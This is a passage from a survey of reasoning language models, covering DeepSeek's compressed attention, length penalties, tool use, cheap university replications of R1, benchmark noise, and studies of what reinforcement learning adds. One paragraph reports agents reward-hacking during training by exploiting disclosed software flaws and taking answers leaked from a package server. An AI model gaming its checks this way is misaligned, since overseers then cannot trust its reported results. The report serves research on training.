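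DeepSeek based its cost figures on measurements of its service running on H800 chips, priced at $2 per chip per hour. Its charts show the cost per token rising much more slowly with length than before. These measurements are better evidence than a count of operations, though they are the company's own.

DeepSeek used some of the computation it saved for more reinforcement learning. It reports that post-training used more than 10% as much computation as pre-training, and that performance kept improving as this budget grew. It does not give the exact ratio or either amount. Its report applies the 10% figure to all of post-training in one place and to reinforcement learning alone in another.

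### Compressed attention in V4 and V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and made the model generally available in August. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the main obstacle to longer reasoning is that the computation attention requires grows with the square of the sequence length. The model alternates two kinds of layer, both of which merge neighboring tokens before storing them.

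In Compressed Sparse Attention, the network stores one entry for every 4 tokens. Each entry is an average of 8 tokens with learned weights, so adjacent entries overlap. An indexer then selects 512 entries in the smaller model, V4-Flash, or 1,024 in V4-Pro. Heavily Compressed Attention stores one entry for every 128 tokens and reads them all. Layers of both kinds also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. In a chain of 50,000 tokens, V4-Flash therefore selects 512 of 12,500 entries in a Compressed Sparse Attention layer and reads about 390 in a Heavily Compressed Attention layer.

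DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache, while V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. V4-Pro's saving in computation is much smaller with shorter contexts. Counting operations from the published layer sizes reproduces the 27% at a million tokens but gives about two thirds at 50,000, because attention is a smaller part of the total and V4-Pro's larger number of active parameters matters more. Most chains of thought are far closer to 50,000 tokens than to a million. The saving in memory applies at both lengths.

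V4.1-Flash followed in September 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), many of its layers reuse the entries stored by an earlier layer, and some also reuse that layer's selection. The model stores most of the cache in a 4-bit format. Together these changes reduce the main cache to 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first large model.

| Design | Cache per token | Cache for 50,000 tokens |
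|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention at R1's size | 250 kB | 12.5 GB |
| R1, latent attention | 70 kB | 3.5 GB |
| V4-Flash | about 3.6 kB | 0.18 GB |
| V4.1-Flash | 0.89 kB | 0.045 GB |

The last two models have fewer layers than R1 and store numbers less precisely, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of compression. They also need a small fixed amount of memory for the latest tokens.

Much of V4.1-Flash's design speeds up prompt processing rather than reasoning. Most of the prompt passes through only the first 20 of the model's 40 layers, with 8 billion active parameters. This suits agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools and process long outputs from them. Each token the model generates still passes through all 40 layers, with 16 billion active parameters compared with V4-Flash's 13 billion, so a short chain of thought may take more computation than it did with V4-Flash.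 The design helps reasoning when the context is long, because going from 4,000 tokens of context to a million raises the computation per new token by only a quarter.

Outsiders can check the structure of these models because DeepSeek publishes the weights. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports running V4-Flash and finding 21 layers that select 512 entries and 20 that use 128-to-1 compression, which matches DeepSeek's description. This confirms the design but not what DeepSeek pays to run it.

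Prices are weaker evidence. DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists an off-peak price of $0.60 per million output tokens, so a 50,000-token chain costs a user 3 cents. V4.1-Flash costs roughly a quarter as much as V4-Pro, but it is also a much smaller model. DeepSeek says it is passing on its savings, though a smaller profit margin could produce the same price.

### Limiting how much a model writes

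The cost of an answer is the cost per token times the number of tokens, so a model that writes three times as much as it needs to can cancel a large saving in attention computation. Alibaba's Qwen3 lets users set a thinking budget to limit this. As with budget forcing in s1, the software cuts off the chain of thought at the limit, in this case by inserting a sentence telling the model to answer from the reasoning so far. This caps the cost but doesn't make the reasoning more concise. Alibaba didn't train Qwen3 specifically to answer from unfinished reasoning, and attributes the ability to the stage that taught it both long reasoning and direct answers. Accuracy rose steadily with the budget on mathematics, programming and science tests.

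DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a length penalty, which discourages long outputs, and trained an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, with a weaker penalty. The table gives DeepSeek's scores, with the average number of output tokens in brackets. Kimi K2 Thinking is a Moonshot model from November 2025.

| Test | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale | Kimi K2 Thinking | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1% (16,000) | 96.0% (23,000) | 94.5% (24,000) | 95.0% (15,000) |
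| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 78.3% (27,000) | 84.5% (45,000) | 78.6% (37,000) | 83.3% (18,000) |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4% (7,000) | 85.7% (16,000) | 84.5% (12,000) | 91.9% (8,000) |
| Codeforces rating | 2386 (42,000) | 2701 (77,000) | – | 2708 (22,000) |

Speciale's longer reasoning goes with higher scores, but length may not explain the whole difference, because DeepSeek also trained it only on reasoning data and added material on mathematical proofs. Speciale needed 3.5 times as many tokens as Google's Gemini to reach about the same Codeforces rating. DeepSeek acknowledges this weakness and adds that V3.2 often rechecks the same result until it runs out of context.

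V4 has three settings: no thinking, high and maximum. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with different length penalties and context limits, then combined them into one model by distillation. V4.1-Flash replaces the three settings with an effort level b from 1 to 100, which the model reads as part of its instructions. During training, an attempt with ℓ reasoning tokens loses

$$\min\left\{C_{\max},\; k_0\, e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\}$$

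from its reward. C_max caps the penalty, L_norm is a reference length, b_min is the lowest level used in training, and k₀ and τ set how strong the penalty is and how fast it fades. If b_min were 1 and τ were 25, each token at level 26 would cost 37% of what it costs at level 1, and each token at level 76 only 5%. DeepSeek compares attempts only with others at the same question and the same level, so a long attempt at high effort never competes with a short one at low effort. Moonshot's length penalty for Kimi k1.5 gave users no such control.

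### Reasoning with tools

A model that can search the web or run code doesn't have to work everything out in its chain of thought. Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to alternate between reasoning and using tools, and says it can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert-written questions, DeepSeek reports that K2 Thinking scores 23.9% without tools and 44.9% with search, while V3.2 rises from 25.1% to 40.8%. Speciale's extra reasoning produced a much smaller gain, raising V3.2's score without tools to 30.6%. Search also supplies facts that reasoning can't, so the comparison partly reflects what this exam tests.

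Each tool result adds to the text the model has to process. R1 discarded its old reasoning when a new message arrived, which would force the model to reason through the problem again after each tool call. V3.2 keeps its reasoning until the user sends another message. V4 keeps all of its reasoning when tools are in use, which its smaller cache makes practical.

Discarding earlier context can improve a model's results. On BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, V3.2 scored 51.4% when it stopped at its limit of 128,000 tokens. Summarizing the history whenever the context was 80% full raised the score to 60.2%, and deleting all earlier tool calls at that point instead raised it to 67.6%. Deleting the calls works about as well as running many searches in parallel and takes far fewer steps.

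Reinforcement learning on tool use needs tasks with automatic checks, and few exist, so DeepSeek had a model build them. In one example, the user wants a three-day trip with no repeated hotels or restaurants and a meal budget that depends on the hotel's price. Finding a valid plan is hard, but a short program can check one. The model wrote the tools, a solution and the checking program, then made the task gradually harder. DeepSeek kept tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. These were a small part of the roughly 85,000 training tasks, most of which involved search or real software.

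On a sample of 50 synthetic tasks, V3.2-Exp solved 12% and the best American model solved 62%. Training on the synthetic tasks alone improved V3.2's results on three outside tests of tool use, while training only on search and code did not. This is one of the few experiments in these reports that tests a single part of the training, and it supports the claim that synthetic tasks can teach skills that transfer to other tasks.

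By V4.1, DeepSeek attributed essentially all its post-training gains to better tasks and environments and none to new algorithms. It also found new forms of reward hacking, with some agents exploiting recently disclosed software flaws and others obtaining answers leaked by a software package server. An agent with access to a computer has more ways to get around an automatic check than a model that only writes answers.

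*Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (2026), cited in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), is the report on Moonshot's next model. According to unverified DeepSeek figures reported in TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, V4.1-Flash beats K3 on every agent and coding test with scores for both, but K3 leads on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The laboratories also learn from each other's reports. For example, DeepSeek cites K3 and GLM-5 as further evidence for a change to its own training optimizer.

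### Did chip scarcity cause these designs?

DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 reports attribute their attention designs to the cost of processing long texts, which any company that serves a reasoning model has to pay. Neither report gives export controls as the reason. Chip scarcity is still a plausible explanation, because a company that can't buy enough chips gains more from getting extra work out of each one. DeepSeek and MiniMax both report costs on H800s, the less capable chips Nvidia made for China.

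The H800's design also counts against a simple causal story. Nvidia mainly reduced the speed at which the chips exchange data and left their memory and most of their computing power intact, whereas latent and sparse attention mainly save memory and computation. A less famous part of V4 addresses slow connections more directly. DeepSeek split the work of the model's experts into small waves so that chips can exchange data while they compute. It designed this scheme to tolerate slower connections and tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, with speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times on general workloads.

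Companies with plenty of chips have worked on the same problem. OpenAI published a sparse form of attention in 2019, before the export controls, and half the layers in its open-weight gpt-oss models of 2025 attend only to nearby tokens. American laboratories rarely publish the architecture of their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether Chinese designs are more efficient or just better documented. The shortage of chips probably made this work more urgent in China, but the published record doesn't show that the designs would have been different without the shortage.

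## University replications on small budgets

DeepSeek published neither its training code nor its full data, so other groups had to rebuild the method to check it. University teams started within days, using models far smaller than R1. Some applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, as DeepSeek had for R1-Zero. If the model improves, the method works without a stronger model to learn from. Others used distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. These replications can show how cheaply an existing ability can be passed on, but they don't test how the stronger model acquired it.

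### Reinforcement learning from a base model

The cheapest attempt was *TinyZero*, in which Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Berkeley trained small Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, a puzzle much like the Game of 24 but with a different target each time. Tom's Hardware reported in *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30* that a model with 3 billion parameters learned to search for solutions and check them. The Independent wrongly reported in *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* that the team had replicated R1 itself. The experiment shows that a small model can learn these skills in one narrow game with simple rules, but it isn't evidence of general reasoning.

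A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had been working on a similar method before R1 came out. In a post on 25 January 2025, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) described training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO on 8,000 MATH problems. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, and its average on five mathematics tests rose from 30.2% to 48.8%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same problems lowered the average to 26.5%, so the gain didn't come simply from seeing more mathematics.

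Qwen2.5 is an unusually favorable starting point because its base models already follow instructions and check their own work. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore repeated the experiment on ten base models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-Math families. They used GRPO, about 8,000 problems per model and a reward for correct answers only. Average scores rose for all ten models. Mistral-Small-24B's average across six tests rose from 27.6% to 49.6%. The trained version also beat the base model by 13 to 30 points on pass@k, for k up to 128, so training did more than make the model's usual answers more reliable.

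The team used GPT-4o to identify checking and backtracking in the models' answers. In Mistral-Small-24B, the share of answers with these behaviors rose from almost none to about half. In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, the behaviors were common from the start and hardly changed. So the "aha moment" that DeepSeek described can be a real change in some base models, while in others the behavior was mostly already present. Counting words such as "wait", as DeepSeek did, can mislead. In DeepSeek-Math-7B, these words stayed rare while GPT-4o found much more checking.

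Zeng and colleagues also tested DeepSeek's decision to skip supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero. When they gave Mistral-Small-24B 2,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning first, it averaged only 33.5% after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data was general and contained little long reasoning, so the result isn't evidence against a cold start like R1's.

The closest replication of DeepSeek's own results, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), came from researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company StepFun, which supplied the computing. They trained Qwen2.5-32B and reached 48.1% on AIME 2024, compared with DeepSeek's 47.0% from the same base model. They used PPO with λ set to 1, the setting at which DeepSeek had found PPO nearly as good as GRPO, and did not penalize the model for drifting from the original.

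Hu and colleagues say they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps. But each of their steps used 8,192 attempts (64 at each of 128 questions), for a total of about 9.8 million over 1,200 steps. If DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run used the same 512 attempts per step as R1-Zero, it made about 5.1 million attempts over its 10,000 steps. The replication may therefore have needed more computation than DeepSeek's run.

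| Project | Starting model | Training questions | Reported cost | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5, 3B | Countdown puzzles | about $30 | – | – |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | 8,000 | 240 H100 hours | 0.3% | 15.6% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-32B | 8,000 | 2,304 H100 hours | 4.5% | 27.2% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 | – | 4.5% | 48.1% |
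| DeepScaleR | Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 40,000 | 3,800 A100 hours ($4,500) | 28.8% | 43.1% |

The chip hours for SimpleRL-Zoo are calculated from the run times in HKUST-NLP's *simpleRL reason*. At $2 per hour, the price DeepSeek and MiniMax assumed for H800s, those hours would cost about $480 and $4,600. Open-Reasoner-Zero's starting score is the one Zeng and colleagues measured for the same base model.

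The gain from 0.3% to 15.6% on AIME matters because DeepSeek had seen no meaningful improvement on that test in its own early 7-billion-parameter experiment. Model size still limits the method. Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 0.2% on AIME, and Open-Reasoner-Zero's 0.5-billion-parameter version reached only 1.0%. Such results would be expected, since the algorithm learns nothing from questions the model never solves.

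DeepScaleR, another Berkeley project, combined distillation with reinforcement learning. Luo, Tan and colleagues started from the smallest model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, which had already learned long reasoning from its teacher. They estimated that repeating DeepSeek's training directly would take at least 70,000 A100 hours even at this size. To save time, they first limited the model to short responses, then raised the limit to 16,000 and later 24,000 tokens. According to the *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview* model card, the first stage ran on 8 chips and the later ones on 32. The project showed that reinforcement learning can further improve a distilled model, which DeepSeek had left for others to test.

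### Imitating a stronger model

Researchers had trained a cheap reasoning model by imitation before R1 was released. NovaSky's *Sky-T1* (2025), also from Berkeley, is subtitled "Train your own O1 preview model within $450". The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 verified answers from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, plus science data from another project. NovaSky rated the result on par with o1-preview, the early version of o1, in mathematics and coding.

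Shanghai Jiao Tong University's LIMO cut the training data much further. Its team picked about 1,000 hard questions by hand, as the s1 project had done, with solutions written partly by R1. The team reasoned that a strong base model already has the knowledge it needs, and that a few good examples can teach it to use that knowledge in long reasoning.

Open-R1, a project led by the American company Hugging Face, collected questions from public forums and competition sites and had R1 solve them, which gave a dataset of about 220,000 mathematics problems. OpenThoughts, a collaboration of mostly American universities, started from an existing set of 17,000 examples and enlarged it to 114,000, then a million, then 1.2 million.

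Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models trained on several of these datasets under the same conditions, averaging over ten runs:

| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's own fine-tuning only | – | 12.3% | 7.3% |
| s1.1 | about 1,000 | 19.0% | 21.0% |
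| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| OpenThoughts, 114,000 version | 114,000 | 30.5% | 26.0% |
| Open-R1 | up to 220,000 | 48.3% | 35.5% |
| OpenThoughts, 1 million version | 1 million | 53.0% | 41.0% |

A thousand examples help a small model, but it learns far more from hundreds of thousands. The datasets differ in quality as well as size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. LIMO's original result came from a 32-billion-parameter model, which probably had more knowledge to draw on.

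For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find out what makes a good training dataset. In most, they changed one choice about the dataset, generated 31,600 examples and fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model. Taking questions from one or two good sources worked better than mixing many. Sampling up to 16 answers per question was a cheap way to enlarge the dataset. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although its own test scores were lower.

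Removing wrong answers from the training data made no significant difference. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, depends on telling right answers from wrong ones. The student model may be learning mainly how to work through a problem at length, which a failed attempt can also demonstrate.

Guha and colleagues trained a model on 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B. It scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Academic groups working in public could therefore improve on DeepSeek's distillation, but they still needed a teacher model that someone else had trained.

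### What the headline costs leave out

The $30 for TinyZero and the $450 for Sky-T1 cover only the final stage of training. Both projects started from models that Alibaba had pre-trained at its own expense and released for free. Sky-T1 also needed QwQ to write its training examples, and two American companies, Lambda Labs and Anyscale, supplied computing. DeepScaleR's $4,500 excludes the cost of training R1 and of the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used for distillation. At the same price per chip hour, the 70,000 hours that Luo and colleagues estimated for a direct replication would cost about $83,000, still excluding the base model.

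The costs reported for university replications usually exclude failed experiments. These figures are useful to a group that wants to repeat a known recipe on a free model, but they are a poor guide to what it costs to create a reasoning model in the first place.

### How much a 30-question test can tell

Most of these projects report scores on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions counting both of that year's papers. One question is worth 3.3 points. If a model answers each of n questions once and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its score is roughly

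$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 40% on 30 questions has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30), or 8.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 58%, and many reported improvements would fit inside it.

Careful groups ask each question many times and average. This helps less than one might think, because there are two sources of error. One is luck in answering, and the other is which questions happened to be on the exam. If the model solves question i with probability pᵢ and attempts it k times, then

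$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{var}(p_i) + \frac{\text{mean}\,[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}{k}\right)$$

Suppose a model takes a 30-question exam and solves half the questions 70% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for an average of 40%. With one attempt per question, random variation in its answers contributes a standard error of 7.1 percentage points, which 64 attempts per question reduce to 0.9. The choice of questions contributes 5.5 points regardless of the number of attempts. Part of the error from question choice cancels when two models take the same exam, but it matters for any claim about mathematical ability in general.

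Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much scores vary by chance by running nine models 20 times each with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the software's random draws. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure can't be right for AIME, since independent answers to 30 questions have a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points. It is probably the gap between the best and worst runs. Either way, a single run is nearly useless for ranking models with similar scores, and LIMO's reported AIME score came from one run.

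The same model's AIME 2024 score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters, and changing the sampling temperature could shift a score by up to 15 points. Hariri and colleagues therefore distinguish repeating an experiment exactly from reproducing the distribution of its results, and argue that a score reflects the whole testing setup as well as the model.

### Claimed gains that shrank

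When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested published models, several gains mostly disappeared. Open-RS, a project that applied reinforcement learning to the same distilled model as DeepScaleR, had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the re-test, its three models scored 28.9% to 31.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from. DeepScaleR's gain held up best, but it fell from 14.3 points to 8.3.

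Zeng and colleagues reported that SimpleRL-Zoo's training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average AIME score over 32 attempts from 8.6% to 24.0%. Hochlehnert and colleagues chose the best settings for each model separately and found a rise from 20.7% to 22.7%. Much of the apparent gain may therefore have come from testing the base model in a way that didn't suit it. On MATH-500, which has enough questions to be more reliable, scores still rose from 64.3% to 76.9% in the re-test.

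Hu and colleagues reported that the 7-billion-parameter version of Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 17.9% on AIME 2024 and 15.6% on AIME 2025, and a re-test gave higher scores of 19.7% and 15.7%. The model also outscored Alibaba's own fine-tuned version of the same base model on five of six tests.

Hochlehnert and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude from a sharp drop in scores between the 2024 and 2025 exams that reinforcement learning tends to overfit. The untrained models' scores drop as well, and DeepScaleR's gain was about 8 points on both exams. Their evidence is stronger for some other models, whose gains on the 2024 exam vanished on the 2025 one. Most of these replications also rely on Qwen2.5. Later controlled experiments found that Qwen2.5 can improve even with meaningless rewards and may have seen some test questions during pre-training.

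The successful replications confirm that DeepSeek's basic method works without its code, data or exact algorithm. Teams at DeepSeek, ByteDance and StepFun, with their university partners, separately trained Qwen2.5-32B to score between 47% and 50% on AIME 2024. None of the replications tested whether the method can bring a base model of V3's size to R1's level.

### The scale open to universities by 2026

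Better software has since lowered the minimum cost of a replication. nano-verl's *Hardware Resource Needed for RL* lists a minimum of two H800 chips for GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model and four for a 14-billion-parameter one. A single H100 is enough for the smaller model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. A long run on this minimum hardware would still be slow.

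The largest experiments have grown much faster. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter base model, about 30 times the size of the largest models in the 2025 replications. By comparison, Liao and colleagues used models of at most 4 billion parameters that year. Academic groups can now test a training idea for a few hundred dollars, but they usually depend on a company to find out whether it still works on a large model.

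## Controlled experiments on what reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to answer a hard question correctly on a single attempt. The training might teach the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might only increase how often the model produces solutions it already found occasionally. In the second case, training will stop helping once the model reliably gives its best answers. From 2025, university groups ran experiments to test which explanation was right, mostly on open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

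Most of these experiments compared a base model with its trained version on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If training has taught the model to solve new problems, the trained version should stay ahead no matter how many attempts each model gets.

### How a base model can overtake its trained version

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 1%. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% but lowers the rate on B to 0.1%. The average pass@k over the two problems is then:

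| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45.1% |
| 10 | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 81.6% |

The trained model is over four times as accurate as the base model on one attempt. The two are nearly level at ten attempts, and the base model leads by 27 points at a hundred.

GRPO could produce such a result because it learns from a question only when some attempts are right and others wrong. With 16 attempts per question, the base model gets mixed results on A about 97% of the time but on B only about 15%. The model therefore learns mostly from A. If B needs a different approach, the model will use that approach less often.

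*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. The team, from Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, compared Qwen2.5 and Llama base models with their SimpleRL-Zoo versions on six mathematics tests. It also tested DAPO's model, models trained for programming, and a model that answers questions about images.

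The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models caught up when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that the trained version solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model missed and failed on four that its starting model solved.

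Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model could plausibly have written the trained model's answers. They used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T}\right)^{1/T}$$

Here T is the length of the answer in tokens, and each p is the probability the model assigns to one of those tokens, given the question and the answer so far. The base model assigned the tokens in the trained model's answers probabilities about as high as those in its own most typical answers. This suggests that training favored solutions the base model could already produce, but the check covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model.

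A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, by contrast, scored well above its base model at every k. Distillation can bring in solutions from a stronger model, whereas reinforcement learning trains only on the model's own attempts.

### How strong the evidence for a narrowing is

Yue and colleagues' results are less uniform than their claim that base models consistently do better when k is large. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms on 2,000 questions from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500. The six algorithms include Reinforce++, which, like GRPO, has no value model.

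| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 96.8% |

In the main comparison, all six algorithms beat the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts, but by at most 1.2 points. A longer GRPO run is better evidence of narrowing, because accuracy on one attempt kept rising while pass@256 on Omni-MATH fell to about five points below the base model's.

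This is partly because training makes a model's answers less varied. Pass@k improved slightly when the trained model's sampling temperature was raised until its output was as random as the base model's, but a gap remained. Training with 32 attempts per question instead of 8 also helped a little. A penalty for drifting from the original model made pass@128 much worse, though it might be expected to preserve variety.

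In mathematics, Yue and colleagues tested only Qwen and Llama models, so other base models might behave differently.

### Reflection before training, and a length bias in GRPO

DeepSeek had presented R1-Zero's tendency to stop and reconsider as something that emerged during reinforcement learning. For *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues at Sea AI Lab and two universities in Singapore gave the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, 500 MATH questions. Some of its answers already included "Aha" or "wait" and went back to check earlier steps. R1-Zero's answers did this more often, but the ones that did weren't necessarily more accurate. The "aha moment" was therefore at least partly an increase in something the base model already did.

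Liu and colleagues also questioned whether R1-Zero's growing answers were a sign of better reasoning. In the usual version of GRPO, leaving out clipping and the drift penalty, the update moves the model in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

where A is an attempt's advantage and |o| its length in tokens. Each token therefore gets a push of A/|o|. Take two wrong answers with an advantage of −0.58, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 10,000. The push against each token is 0.00058 in the short answer and 0.000058 in the long one. Among wrong answers, the long ones get the weaker penalty per token, so training favors them. Among right answers the division has the opposite effect, because each token in a short answer gets a stronger push upward. A model that is often wrong can thus learn to write at greater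 length without reasoning any better.

GRPO's formula for the advantage contains another bias because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is small when nearly all the attempts are right or nearly all are wrong. With 8 right attempts out of 16 the standard deviation is 0.5, and with 1 out of 16 it is 0.24. The division therefore scales up the harder question's advantages about twice as much as the medium question's, and it does the same for very easy questions.

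Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". Wrong answers stopped growing longer, and accuracy didn't fall. After 27 hours of training with this method on eight A100 chips, a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of the 30 problems.

The bias may explain some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers, but probably not all of it. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek raised the length limit, so some of the extra text was probably useful. The bias can't explain why base models overtook the SimpleRL-Zoo models, because Zeng and colleagues divided by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token the same weight regardless of the length of its answer.

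### Training with random and wrong rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly draws out what a model already knows, an accurate reward might matter less than expected. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), at the University of Washington and elsewhere, tested this in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same questions in each run but varied what earned a reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

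| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points | +15.3 points |
| The model's own majority answer | +27.1 | – |
| A specific wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Chance (a reward for half the attempts) | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Any answer in the required format | +13.8 | +10.3 |

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the MATH-500 gain that correct rewards did, even though they contain no information about mathematics. The gain from rewarding wrong answers is easier to explain, because many of those answers were close to the right ones and so the training rewarded mostly sound reasoning.

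The effect was largely specific to Qwen. Llama models and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong. Test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards the majority answer, also worked on Qwen but often failed on other families. Even on Qwen, correct rewards clearly did better on AIME 2025, an exam written after the model's training data cutoff. The other rewards changed scores on that exam by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

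Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's unusual tendency to write code in its answers. Before training, the model wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to over 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but the same instruction lowered Llama's scores.

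Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because of clipping, which limits how far training updates push a token's probability. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so without clipping, random pushes up and down should cancel out. With clipping, once a token's probability has risen by 20%, the algorithm ignores further upward pushes but still applies downward ones. Once the probability has fallen by 20%, it ignores further downward pushes but still applies upward ones. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach either limit, but one at 0.9 can reach only the lower limit, because a 20% rise would take it above 1. Clipping therefore favors upward pushes for tokens that are already very likely, which makes the model more likely to write what it already tends to write.

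When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, scores rose or fell by chance. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the mechanism open, but their February 2026 revision made clipping the main explanation. They also now say that large gains from random rewards need not be real improvements in ability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied a model's output is.

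Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most understated how well the model performed before training, which makes the gains from training look larger. For example, Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its standard chat format but 69.0% when given only the bare question. In *Spurious Rewards*, training on random rewards brought the model to about 71%. The two groups used different test settings, but a better prompt could evidently produce most of that gain.

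Correct rewards brought the model to 78.5%, well above its score when given only the bare question. They also changed its behavior differently, with the share of answers containing code rising at first, then falling as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. Correct rewards therefore seem to teach something that random ones don't.

### Test questions in the pre-training data

Some of what reinforcement learning draws out of a model may be memorized test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory looked for signs of this. They gave models the first 60% of each test question and counted how often the models completed it word for word.

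| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

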